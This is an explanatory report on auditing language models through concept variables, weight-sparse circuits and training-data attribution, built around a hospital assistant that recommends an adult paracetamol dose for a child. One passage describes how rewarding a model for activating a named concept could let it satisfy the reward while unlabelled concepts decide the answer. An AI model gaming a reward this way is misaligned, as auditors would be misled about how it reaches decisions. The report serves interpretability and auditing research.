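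Steerling-8B's contribution score averaged 0.876 after mid-training. From that score alone, we can conclude only that the average known share is between 0 and 0.876. The unknown concepts can make a big difference to the score. When Madsen and colleagues compressed the embeddings of the unknown concepts in a smaller model and changed nothing else, its contribution score fell from about 0.90 to 0.80.

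A perfect score can be meaningless, because removing the residual guarantees a score of 1. Madsen and colleagues also trained a small model without the residual, and it was worse at predicting text. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, was about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with the residual, so they kept the residual.

Both the contribution score and the known share can also understate the influence of concepts whose contributions offset each other. They add up the contributions within each part before taking the magnitude, so known concepts that contribute +20 and −15 count as 5. An auditor would want to see the +20 and the −15, since a fault in either concept could change the answer.

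### How well the labels fit the variables

To check the labels, Madsen and colleagues find the tokens whose logits each known concept raises most, then have Mistral rate how well these tokens match the concept's name and description. After mid-training, a random sample of concepts averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that the tokens mostly fit, with minor noise, and 3 means that a significant number are off-topic. The typical concept therefore pushes the output in roughly the direction its name suggests.

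This result is more convincing because the average had already reached 3.73 during pretraining, when no loss directly trained the model for it. Mid-training included short phases that rewarded concepts for promoting related words, so the small rise to 3.77 is less informative.

The test covers only how a concept affects the output, not what activates the concept, because it uses the embedding and ignores the activation. A variable called "adult dosing" could make all the right words more likely and still be active in questions about children.

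Madsen and colleagues use the concept loss to measure whether the right concepts are active, and report a value of 0.002. This low value is weak evidence of good detection because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. Suppose a chunk has eight labels, about the average number that Mistral rated per chunk in the check on held-out text. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would then have a loss of about 0.0022, so the reported figure is too coarse to distinguish good detection from the output of such a program. It would be more useful to know how many of the labelled concepts the model finds and how many it reports by mistake.

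### Only the last step is open to view

An auditor can use input attribution to investigate why the 32 main layers gave "adult dosing" an activation of 0.8, which concept attribution does not explain. The auditor masks "four-year-old" and "16 kilograms" together and checks whether the activation rises. If it barely changes, the main layers made little use of the patient's age and weight in setting it. If it rises sharply, the model did use the information, but not enough to change the dose. This test helps to locate the fault, but it doesn't explain the calculation that led to it.

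A list of topics is also a poor description of reasoning. Atlas's concepts mostly describe what a text is about, while the right answer for the child comes from multiplying 15 by 16. A high activation for "arithmetic" would show that the passage involves calculation, but not whether the model multiplied the correct numbers.

A concept close to the output may also merely describe it. An auditor learns little from finding that a concept called "round numbers" contributed strongly to "1000". "Adult dosing" is a better explanation because it could have supported many other answers, and because it gives the auditor something to test, such as whether the assistant makes the same mistake with other drugs.

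### Whether arbitrary labels would do as well

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how badly named concepts can mislead. They tested image classifiers in which both the step from picture features to concepts and the step from concepts to answer were linear. On ImageNet100, a standard set of pictures, such classifiers reached over 85% accuracy even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. The reason is simple algebra. If *f(x)* is the list of picture features, applying one linear step *W_c* and then another, *W_f*, is the same as applying a single one:

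W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)

The classifier can therefore learn the best direct mapping from features to answer, whatever names the researchers give the intermediate values. Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear step to prevent this. They also recommend routinely comparing relevant with irrelevant concepts as a test.

Steerling-8B has a similar weakness for a different reason. This result does not apply to it directly, because it passes its activations through a non-linear function and trains them against labels. But its unknown concepts and residual make up for whatever the known concepts lack. If Guide Labs shuffled Atlas's labels and retrained the model, the text might be just as fluent and the contribution score just as high.

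The score for how well concepts match their labels would probably fall, as it did in the experiment with teacher forcing. Training on shuffled labels would be a more direct test, because it would show which reported scores depend on meaningful labels.

### Leakage and its defence

Labels can also be accurate as far as they go and still be incomplete. *Mutual information*, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A tells us about B. Let *Cᵢ* be the true value of a concept and *Ĉᵢ* the variable that represents it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage:

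- *Inter-concept leakage*, I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ): the variable reveals more about another concept than the true value would.
- *Task leakage*, I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y): the variable reveals more about the answer *Y* than the true value would.

Leakage is easy when activations can take any value between 0 and 1. A model could set "adult dosing" to 0.71 for adult men and 0.74 for adult women, and an auditor would see two nearly identical values.

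Most researchers in the field regard leakage as a defect. Changing the variable may also change the extra information, with unpredictable results, and reading the label isn't enough to reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Leakage can also let a model rely on coincidental patterns in its training data, which may not hold elsewhere and may involve attributes such as sex or race.

One remedy is to allow concepts only the values 0 and 1. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, says that this often reduces accuracy because it discards the finer information in a probability. In Park's own comparison of standard designs, accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on a set of bird pictures and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Park's new design, which uses yes-or-no concepts but also models which ones tend to occur together, reached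 72.4% on the birds. Yes-or-no concepts therefore need not reduce accuracy much if the list of concepts is good.

Espinosa Zarlenga is more concerned with incomplete lists. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a model without leakage will struggle to recognise reptiles. Real lists nearly always have such gaps, so Espinosa Zarlenga argues that useful models need some leakage, and calls it benign if the extra information makes up for what the list lacks and the information about each concept stays in a separate component that a user can change without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, training adds a loss that penalises wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value.

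Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on bird pictures with only 22 concepts. A model limited to these concepts identified 47.6% of the species correctly, compared with 73.3% for a model that also had 500 unlabelled variables and was trained with the extra loss. Both models detected the concepts about equally well, and the second became more accurate as users corrected its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five variables with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the strict model. Without the extra loss, the average was 2.01.

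This is good evidence that a model can use unlabelled information and still respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that the labels explain the model. The unlabelled variables raised accuracy by nearly 26 percentage points, so they must matter a great deal, even if few of them are among the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that a strict model would explain no more and would be much less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that leakage can be harmful, and does not try to rebut the concerns about safety. Some leaky models in the same tests hardly responded to corrections.

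For an auditor, the location of the extra information matters most. Steerling-8B has an openly unlabelled channel, which Espinosa Zarlenga's definition also counts as leakage. This channel limits what an auditor can learn, but the auditor can see that something is missing. Extra information inside a variable called "adult dosing" is more dangerous, because the auditor will wrongly attribute its effects to adult dosing.

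Steerling-8B's teacher forcing closely resembles Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, since both train a model to predict from correct concept values. The independence loss offers much less protection because it adjusts only the unknown concepts. If the "adult dosing" variable also carries the patient's sex, the loss pushes that information out of the unknown part but leaves it in the "adult dosing" variable, where the label is wrong.

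An auditor could test for this by collecting questions that are all plainly about adult doses, half about men and half about women, and checking whether the activation of "adult dosing" predicts the patient's sex. If the questions are otherwise alike and the activation predicts it better than chance, the variable is leaking information about the patient's sex.

### Concepts as a design choice

Madsen and colleagues want developers to treat interpretability as a design constraint, alongside performance. Someone then has to decide before training which concepts the model will have. Guide Labs mostly let the training text determine Atlas's concepts. About 38% of them belong to science and 8% to medicine, which reflects what the documents were about. Only about 38 labels concern references to demographic groups, and 8 relate to alignment. A hospital or regulator would probably want separate concepts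 for children's and adults' doses, and might have little use for thousands of concepts from mathematics.

Tapli and colleagues suggest that experts could write lists for their own fields, such as a haematologist's list of cell features. They also propose checking a list before training. For each picture, an existing model measures how well every concept fits, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The entropy of the probabilities is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all fit about equally well. With four concepts, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal probabilities have 1.39. Low entropy suggests that the list can be used to tell pictures apart, though it can't show that an expert would use these concepts.

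Madsen and colleagues describe their fixed list as a first attempt. They would like future lists to grow over time, with users able to define and extend them. They also suggest rewarding models for the concepts they use to reach an answer, as well as for the answer. For example, a hospital's developer could reward an assistant for relying on the concept "paediatric dosing" when the patient is a child.

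That proposal would create a new incentive for leakage. The assistant could earn the reward by activating "paediatric dosing" while unlabelled concepts, or extra information inside the labelled ones, determined the dose. Developers who tried this approach would have to measure the known share and test for leakage throughout training.

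## Making the weights themselves readable

Concept attribution does not explain the main layers of a model such as Steerling-8B. Some researchers try to simplify such layers by training models with so few connections that a person can follow a calculation from input to output. After training, they work out what each part stands for.

### Circuits, and why ordinary weights make them large

A channel is one entry in the list of numbers that a model's layers update at each position. Layers contain neurons, which apply a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of channels, and attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. A circuit is the part of the model that produces a particular behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe circuits whose nodes are single neurons, single channels inside attention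 heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. The edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. With 2,048 channels, ten neurons have 40,960 connections. Dense models also seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. If this hypothesis, called superposition, is right, no small group of neurons holds everything the model represents about a patient's age. A circuit for dosing would need many neurons, most of which are also used for unrelated computations.

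Dense models may be less tangled than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits in ordinary models are as sparse when described in terms of neurons as when described in terms of sparse autoencoder features.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After every update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero by the end of that period. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each node location.

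This makes it expensive to spread a concept over many channels, because each extra channel uses up some of the few permitted weights.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a gate. An open gate leaves the node alone, and a closed gate freezes it at its average value over the training text, which is a form of ablation. A search then adjusts the gates to minimise

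task loss + λ × (number of open gates)

where λ sets the price of keeping a node. They usually look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

A circuit is *sufficient* if the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen, and *necessary* if the model fails when only the circuit is frozen. Sufficiency alone proves little, since the whole model is sufficient for anything it can do. Gao and colleagues' circuits were sufficient, and they were also necessary, since freezing the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

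### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another gives the type, with a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer compares a number called the query with a number at each earlier position, called the key. The keys come from the quote detector, so the head attends mostly to the opening quote.
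3. The head copies the quote type from there to the current position.
4. A positive value raises the logit of the closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

The share of attention that position *i* receives is

aᵢ = exp(q kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q kⱼ)

where *q* is the query and *kᵢ* the key. Suppose that q k is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other positions. The opening quote then gets 403 / 413, or about 98% of the attention, and the head copies its type almost unchanged.

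The query seems to be the same whatever the text. To check, Gao and colleagues fixed it at a constant across all the training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147. The explanation of the other parts is less general. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but this circuit uses only 9 of them. Some nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data, but others don't.

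A circuit for closing lists gave a harder test because it predicted mistakes. The model must write one closing bracket for a flat list and two for a nested one. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. To use invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. They also got the sparse model to make the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list.

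These predictions are better evidence than a low task loss because they are about how the full model behaves on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. But Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### Smaller circuits, and what they cost

Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss, at any given level of task performance.

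There is still a trade-off between capability and interpretability. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. A larger model eases the trade-off. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both the predictions and the circuits improved. The larger model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. Training on more text also improved the predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

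Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers. Nonzero weights at scattered positions don't form such blocks, so the chip either wastes time multiplying by zero or uses much slower circuitry. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind can never match the efficiency of dense ones.

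Limiting the number of active neurons might be cheaper than limiting the number of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at any position. To reproduce a single prediction with at least 95% of the model's original probability, they needed a median of 12 neurons. These circuits leave out the attention heads, so they explain only part of the calculation. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

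L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where *M* is the number of neurons per layer as a multiple of the number of channels, and *K* is the number that can be active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider brings it back down. The cost is higher when the comparison is with a model that has no limit at all. A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer had the same loss as the sparse one with 8,192.

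### When a small circuit misrepresents the model

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on short stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only some sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then checked whether the search for circuits was producing spurious mechanisms. One test used a nonsense task, in which the "right" continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The search can therefore produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have, although it needs more nodes to do so.

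Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Every sentence used to search for circuits paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the first person's gender or from the opposite of the second person's. These methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero because they relied on the second person's gender, a shortcut that could not explain the full model's answers. In other circuits, nodes changed their meaning once the rest of the model was frozen.

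This is a failure of validity as Madsen and colleagues define it, because the model was never trained to run with nearly everything frozen. Drori's search may have made the problem worse by setting nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Drori used zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits also fall short of a stricter test, in which a node outside the circuit can take any value it has on ordinary text. A commenter on Drori's post proposes ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the outside nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on errors that happen to cancel out.

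Drori's results are evidence against the search, not against sparse training. But the 16-fold figure depends on a similar search, and Drori recommends checking whether that figure holds with a more faithful one.

### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a bridge between the two before each attention and neuron block. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. During training, they penalised translation errors. They also ran hybrids, which start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

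To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave both four-layer models a string that opened with a double quote. They found the sparse model's channel for the quote type and calculated how much it would have to change to indicate a single quote. They multiplied this change by the bridge's weights for that channel and added the result to the dense model's internal values. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if it were "while True", but the effect was weaker.

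These are two hand-picked examples in a very small model. They show that a readable channel in one model can identify a useful edit in another, but the dense model may still calculate the quote type differently.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model from scratch. They approximate each of a dense model's weight matrices by the product of two sparse ones:

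W ≈ AB

Each intermediate unit then reads from a few inputs, through *A*, and writes to a few outputs, through *B*. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start, and the conversion used less than 1% as much text. The converted model's circuits were necessary on all four test tasks. Freezing the circuits of the model trained from scratch did little or no harm on two of these tasks, though that model had been trained without the limit on activity.

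The method takes much less compute, but the fine-tuned replacement is no longer the original model. Before fine-tuning, its loss was 3.90 because the approximation errors had added up. An auditor would have to check that the replacement makes the same mistakes as the model in use.

### Whether a single weight can be explained

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a weight matters across all of a model's training text.

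They set one weight to zero and find the places where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a description *f*, they restore the weight only where *f* applies, and then only where it doesn't:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / ΔCE

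score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

CE₀ is the original model's loss, and ΔCE is the rise in loss when the weight is set to zero everywhere. CE_f is the loss when the weight is restored only where the description applies, and CE_¬f is the loss when it is restored only where the description doesn't apply. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only in the other places lowers the loss to 2.3409, an inverse of 0.1, so the score is 0.9. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

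The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is for the strictest test, which scores each description on ten fresh samples of text and requires a reliably high average.

| Model | Same text | Fresh text | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
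| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is more favorable than the strictest results. The gap between sparse and dense models is still large, and it widens as the test gets harder. The order of the four models stayed the same when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used other language models to write the descriptions, although the percentages changed by up to about 30 points.

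At least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the descriptions can't express. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best description based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A description that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the description covers when the weight matters but not what it does.

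### What an auditor could use now

A hospital could not run its assistant as a weight-sparse model, because the interpretable ones have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights and write simple code or children's stories. Steerling-8B, by comparison, has 8 billion weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the OpenAI project, describes having to pretrain a new model as a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. Large parts of the sparse models also remain unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

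An auditor with access to a model's weights could try Yan and colleagues' method on part of the model. They have applied it to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, and it produced circuits with fewer connections than competing methods did. One matrix is a small part of the path from "four-year-old" to "1000". Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. Dosing questions might be another candidate, but nobody has yet shown that this approach works in a model large enough to answer them.

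Circuits from small models can already suggest what to test in large ones. The list-closing circuit failed because it averaged a signal over a growing text, and the same failure appeared in dense models whose circuits nobody had traced. A hospital's assistant might lose track of a child's age in a similar way. To find out, an auditor could state the age once at the start of a patient's record, add more and more irrelevant notes, and check whether the recommended dose drifts towards an adult's. The test needs only the assistant's input and output text.

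## Tracing an output to training data

Concepts and circuits can help an auditor find where in a model an adult dose came from, but they do not identify the documents that taught it. A hospital needs those documents if it wants better training text, and so does a publisher that wants payment for its work. But "this came from that document" can mean four different things:

- *Textual match*: the document contains the same words as the output.
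- *Similarity*: the model represents the document and the output in a similar way.
- *Influence*: the output would change if developers trained the model again without the document.
- *Citation*: the document was in the prompt, and the answer names it as a source.

Suppose the assistant tells the nurse to give "1,000 milligrams every six hours" and cites the hospital's dosing guideline, which the software added to the prompt. Each claim could then be about a different document.

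| Claim | How to check it | Document in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Textual match | Search the training text for the same words | An adult leaflet with the phrase "1,000 milligrams every six hours" |
| Similarity | Compare the model's representations | A correct web page about paracetamol for young children |
| Influence | Retrain without the document | Example answers from post-training that give doses without asking for an age |
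| Citation | Read the document, then ask again without it | The hospital's guideline, which gives 15 milligrams per kilogram |

Deleting the leaflet might change nothing, because hundreds of others contain the same phrase. Deleting the web page would remove correct information. Rewriting the example answers would help, but they may be about other drugs and share no distinctive wording with the output. The guideline doesn't need to change, because the assistant cited it but didn't follow it.

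### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search tool for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest model, the tool covers all 4.6 trillion tokens of training text, from pretraining to post-training. It takes about 4.5 seconds to trace an average response of 458 tokens.

The tool is fast because its makers sorted every position in the training text in advance by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary orders its entries. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the output, the software looks up the output from that word onward in the sorted list. Text beginning "1,000 milligrams for a four-year-old" might fall between "1,000 milligrams for a fever" and "1,000 milligrams for adults". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, so a single lookup finds "1,000 milligrams for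 a". The software repeats the lookup for every word of the output and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases. To find the distinctive ones, the software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of output. With invented frequencies, "the use of" might score 5% × 0.05% × 3%, or about 1 in 1.3 million. "Paracetamol overdose" might score 0.0002% × 0.0005%, or 1 in 100 billion, so it counts as more distinctive despite being shorter. The software then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword search formula that scores documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o gave the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50, so many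 results are only partly on topic.

A textual match is easy to verify, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is correct. The adult leaflet is accurate, for example, but it doesn't support the child's dose. Exact matching also misses paraphrases, such as "one gram" for "1,000 milligrams", and requires the complete training text, which many developers keep private.

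### Similarity search in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B's training data attribution searches for documents with a similar meaning. It works in three steps:

1. The model processes a chunk of its own output, and the software averages the hidden states into one list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network, the projection, turns this into a list of 1,024 numbers.
3. The software compares the new list with stored lists for about 11 billion training chunks and returns the closest. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

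The stored lists come from a version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a much smaller model, rather than from Steerling-8B. Guide Labs saved them while labelling the corpus for Atlas.

This choice conflicts with a requirement that Madsen and colleagues set earlier in the same paper, that similarity is meaningful only if it reflects the model's own representation, "not an externally imposed metric". They say a search meets this requirement automatically when it uses the encoder that feeds the model's predictions. Steerling-8B's search uses that encoder for the output but not for the training documents.

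The projection does not solve the problem. Its training minimises

1 − cos(ê, e*)

where *ê* is the projection's list for a chunk and *e\** is the Qwen model's list for the same chunk. If the projection were perfect, the two would point in the same direction, and the search would return exactly what it would return if someone gave the output's text straight to the Qwen model. Any other model that wrote the same sentence would get the same documents. Steerling-8B's own view of the text can affect the ranking only through the projection's errors.

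The search is therefore best understood as a way to find training text on the same subject. An auditor could use it to check whether the corpus contains good paediatric dosing advice. Madsen and colleagues disclaim any causal account, but they also call the method a scalable proxy for influence, which would need to be tested against retraining. A first test that needs less compute would be to run Steerling-8B over a sample of training chunks, rank them by its own hidden states and compare the result with the index.

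Guide Labs did test the index itself. To save space, the index compresses each stored list from 4,096 bytes to 64, and it searches only the 16 groups of chunks closest to the query. Madsen and colleagues searched for each of 1,000 chunks drawn from the index, and the chunk appeared in the top ten results 96.8% of the time. So compression and partial search rarely lose a chunk when the query matches it exactly. But because the queries came from the index, the test does not measure how well the projection handles new output. It also does not measure whether the other nine results are relevant, or whether any of them affected what the model wrote.

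### Influence functions

The claim that a training document influenced an output matters most for repairs and is the hardest to check. Retraining a large model repeatedly, leaving out each document in turn, is impractical, so researchers estimate each document's effect with influence functions, a method from statistics.

Let *g_d* be the gradient of the training penalty on document *d*, which shows how the penalty changes as each weight changes. Let *g_q* be the same for the output *q*. In an ideal finished model, the gradients of all *n* training documents average to zero. Removing *d* upsets this balance, and the weights shift by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g_d to restore it. *H* is the Hessian, a table that records how sharply the average penalty curves in every direction. The shift changes the penalty on the output by (1/n) g_q · H⁻¹ g_d. Without the constant 1/n, this is the influence score:

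I(d, q) = g_q · H⁻¹ g_d

A positive score means that the output would become less likely without the document.

A model with only two weights shows why curvature matters. Suppose the curvature is 4 for one weight and 0.5 for the other, and g_q is (2, 1). A leaflet with gradient (3, 0) and an example answer with gradient (1, 3) then compare as follows:

| | Without curvature | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
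| Leaflet | 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 | 2×3/4 + 1×0/0.5 = 1.5 |
| Example answer | 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 | 2×1/4 + 1×3/0.5 = 6.5 |

The example answer has more influence because it acts on a weight that the rest of the training data barely constrains.

For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* has 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches. GradSim ignores curvature and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients. K-FAC and its extension EK-FAC estimate each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices.

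### Where the estimates fail against retraining

The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum, where the penalty curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train language models that far, and the penalty often curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces *H* with *H* + λI, where *I* is the identity matrix. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) explains that a large λ stabilises the calculation but biases the answer.

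Damping also changes what the score measures. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, influence functions approximate the "proximal Bregman response" rather than the effect of retraining without a document. This response is roughly the effect of adjusting the finished model to count one document less, while keeping the model's weights and outputs close to what they were. This can be worth measuring, but a hospital can't use it to learn what an assistant retrained without the document would do.

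Estimates of how a single training example affects a model have matched poorly with the results of retraining without it. Ma and Nyarko tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and, with 110,000 weights, is small enough to retrain many times. Their estimator did at least as well as the best existing methods, yet its scores had a correlation of only about 0.02 with the true effect of removing one example. When they added up the scores to predict how models trained on random subsets of the data would behave, the correlation was 0.49. According to *IMU* (2025), a paper on removing data from trained models, Basu and colleagues had also found that influence estimates were unreliable in deep networks and that their accuracy depended on depth, width and other design choices.

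Random differences between training runs can swamp the effect of one example, and redundancy makes that effect even smaller. If a thousand leaflets give the adult dose, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so even a perfect estimate of each leaflet's influence would be close to zero, although removing all thousand might change the answer completely. For widely repeated facts, influence is therefore more informative about groups of documents than about single ones.

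### What the top-ranked documents contain

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential documents contain the information a model needs in order to learn. They trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences relevant to a chosen fact or grammatical rule. For cases that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, they checked whether influence scores identified the removed sentences.

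The results varied widely. For the use of "there are" with words such as "few", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while plain BM25 reached 100%. For facts, in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did.

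In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained only half the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% contained both halves. The test is slightly harsh, because the removed text also included some sentences that named only one half. But an auditor who opened these documents to find where the model learned a fact would usually not find the fact there.

Another result from the same experiment casts more doubt on the idea that an output has a source. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences stating the relevant facts from Wikipedia, the model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, because it could still guess many of them from related text. A model could likewise learn to answer "1,000" from the text that usually surrounds mentions of paracetamol, even if no document recommended that dose for a child.

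### What redundancy does to attribution

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark that changes one feature of the training data at a time. They taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion weights, so only their own documents could have been the source. One task used made-up functions that always return the same value, and another used arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. If *N* documents taught a fact, the score was the share of those documents ranked in the top *N*.

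TRAK, an influence method that compresses gradients with random projections, scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC scored 0.70 when each function had one document. With 50 differently worded documents for each function, TRAK's score fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions lowered TRAK's score almost to zero. No gradient-based method scored above 0.32 on the sorting rules.

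BM25 did well throughout, helped by the distinctive function names and rule words, while a method that compared the model's own final representations did consistently badly. That method used only the last token of each text, so its poor results are weak evidence about Steerling-8B's search, but they suggest that using a model's own encoder does not guarantee useful results.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to averaging scores over all the tokens in a document. Suppose one token in a relevant 200-token document scores 10 and the rest score 0, while every token in an irrelevant document scores 0.1. The averages are 0.05 and 0.1, so the irrelevant document ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest scores in each document gives 1 and 0.1, so the relevant document ranks first.

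The standard training penalty adds to the problem. Its gradient for a token that the model predicts with probability *p* is

∇L = (1 − p) ∇L_odds

where L_odds = −log(p / (1 − p)) is a penalty based on the odds. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to give the crucial token a probability of 99%, the factor 1 − p shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth. The better the model has learned the fact, the fainter the trace. Using the odds-based penalty removes this factor.

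One test used 50 documents per function along with distracting documents. For a method that simply multiplies gradients, averaging the top ten tokens raised the score from 0.01 to 0.30. The odds-based penalty alone raised it to 0.35, and using both raised it to 1.00. So the gradients did contain the evidence, but the usual calculation failed to pick it up.

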